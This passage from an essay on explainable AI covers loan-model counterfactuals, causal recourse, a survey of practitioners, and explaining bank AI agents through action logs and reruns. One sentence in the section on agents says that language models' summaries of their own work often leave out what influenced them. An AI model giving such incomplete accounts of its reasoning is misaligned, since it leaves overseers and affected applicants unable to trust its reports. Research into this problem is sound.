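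If no change in *A*(*x*) brings her risk down to 0.60, she has no recourse. In the loan model, this is true of anyone with a genuine missed payment who can't reduce her debts. An ordinary counterfactual search could hide this by reporting a change she can't make. A bank could look for such people before it starts using a model, and then decide whether it is acceptable to refuse them whatever they do.

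The formula still assumes that she can change one entry without changing the others. Suppose another bank subtracts an applicant's debts from her savings and approves her if the result is at least −£2,000. She has £6,000 in savings and £12,000 in debts, so her result is −£6,000 and the bank refuses her. According to the counterfactual explanation, she would qualify if she owed £4,000 less. She pays off £4,000 from her savings, which leaves her with £2,000 in savings and £8,000 in debts. Her result is still −£6,000, so the bank refuses her again.

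The counterfactual was true, because the bank would have approved someone with savings of £6,000 and debts of £8,000. It failed as advice because paying the debt used up the savings. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) deals with this by searching for actions instead of altered files. The condition becomes

*f*(*x*ₐ) ≤ 0.60

where *x*ₐ is her whole file after action *a* has had all its effects, including those on other entries. A causal model supplies these effects. This approach can also find easier routes, since a better-paid job might raise her income, increase her savings and let her pay off debts at the same time.

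Such advice depends on a causal model, and if the model is wrong, so is the advice. The bank's data show that people with higher incomes tend to have lower debts, but not what would happen to this applicant's debts if her income rose. The bank also has to guess which changes are hard for her. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a modest remedy, which is to offer her several counterfactuals and let her choose, since she knows better than the bank whether it would be easier to move her savings, work longer hours or borrow less.

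Even good advice can become outdated. A loan applicant may spend a year reducing her debts as advised, then find that the bank has retrained its model or lowered its limit. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but that would be a business commitment, which no explanation method can guarantee.

Recourse is also the wrong remedy for an unfair decision, because the applicant has to adapt while the model stays the same. If the model penalises her postcode, she might qualify by moving house, but she would have good grounds to complain that the bank penalised her for where she lives. A bank that offers recourse therefore still has to give people a way to contest its decisions.

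### What practitioners find difficult

A survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that people who apply explanation methods seldom have these legal duties in mind. When describing the goals of a recent project, only three (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations. Twenty wanted to enhance trust, and the same number wanted to understand patterns in their data.

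| Answer | Number of 34 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used feature attribution | 24 | 70.6% |
| Used counterfactual explanations | 9 | 26.5% |
| Found it hard to understand results or explain them to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| Evaluated correctness with a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Named regulatory compliance as a goal | 3 | 8.8% |

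Respondents could choose several methods, and some used both attributions and counterfactuals. Still, 24 used attributions and nine used counterfactuals, which is a problem for refused applicants because the Court of Justice's suggestion about changed data resembles a counterfactual.

The two difficulties that 15 people reported are closely related to what the law requires. If a bank can't check an explanation's quality, it doesn't know whether the explanation describes the procedure "actually applied", and if it can't explain the result to an applicant, it hasn't made that result intelligible.

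Nine people outside the group of 34 had used only interpretable models. Three of them also struggled to understand their results or explain them to end users. The sample is far too small for a comparison, but the result fits the experiments in which people could read a simple model and still misused it.

The survey is weak evidence about industry. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia and six in companies, so few of them would have had to send anyone a legally required explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Even if the 34 had been chosen at random, the true share with compliance as a goal could lie anywhere between about 3% and 23%. A survey of banks' compliance departments might give a very different figure. The researchers did not ask any refused applicants what they had received and whether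 it had helped, which would be the most direct way to find out what they lack.

### Chatbots and agents

An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using other software, is much harder to explain than a lending model that produces one score from one file. Suppose a bank's agent reads an applicant's email, fetches her credit record, gets a score from the lending model, searches the bank's policies and sends her a refusal. She may want to know where the process went wrong, whose data it used, whether anyone approved the refusal and whether the bank can reverse it.

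A feature attribution for the final message wouldn't answer these questions. It might show that the words "missed payment" in the agent's notes led to the refusal, even though the mistake happened three steps earlier, when the agent fetched the record of someone else with the same name. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, observe that a real system may consist of hundreds of interacting models, data pipelines and other software components. A faithful explanation of one component can therefore miss the cause of a mistake.

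Explaining every step separately lets errors accumulate. If each explanation is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all the explanations for a 20-step task will be right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A summary by the agent would be easier to read, but language models often leave out what influenced them, as the experiments with hints showed.

A record of the agent's actions is a better starting point. Ordinary software can log which files the agent opened, which tools it used, what they returned and who gave permission. The applicant could check an entry such as "opened the credit record of a person born in 1961" against what she knows, much as participants in the maze studies could check a path. The log wouldn't explain why the agent chose each step, but she wouldn't need to know that for many complaints.

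The bank could also rerun the task from a chosen step with one thing changed. Agents don't always act the same way twice, so the bank would have to repeat the test many times. If the agent refused the application in 18 of 20 runs with the original record and in 2 of 20 with the corrected one, the original record was very probably the reason for the refusal. The bank would have to block real emails and payments during these runs, and long tasks would make them expensive.

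Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty go further and suggest that explaining the algorithms may sometimes be unnecessary. They want explanations to help people learn, and think it could be enough to tell users about a system's limitations or let them probe it with their own inputs. This fits a chatbot that someone uses every day and can gradually come to understand, but works less well for a refused applicant, who deals with the bank's agent once and needs to know about that one decision. Their paper argues for this position without testing it on users. They also recognise the risk that a simplified explanation can give people a sense of understanding without teaching them anything.

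More recent work leaves much of this open. The conversational explanations that Kim and colleagues and Mathur and Desai describe are still proposals, and Sunny's small study covered a single loan score. A study that addressed the problem directly would give people a completed task with a mistake hidden in one of its steps. It would measure whether they could find the mistake from a log, a written summary or the result of a rerun, and how often they blamed the wrong step.

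The legal rights cover some agent actions better than others. When an agent refuses someone a loan, the GDPR's "procedure" presumably includes the agent's steps as well as the final score, so a proper answer would include a log of those steps. But if an agent deletes a user's files or books the wrong flight, that probably isn't the kind of decision the GDPR or Article 86 covers. The user would then depend on whatever records the company running the agent chooses to keep and share with her.
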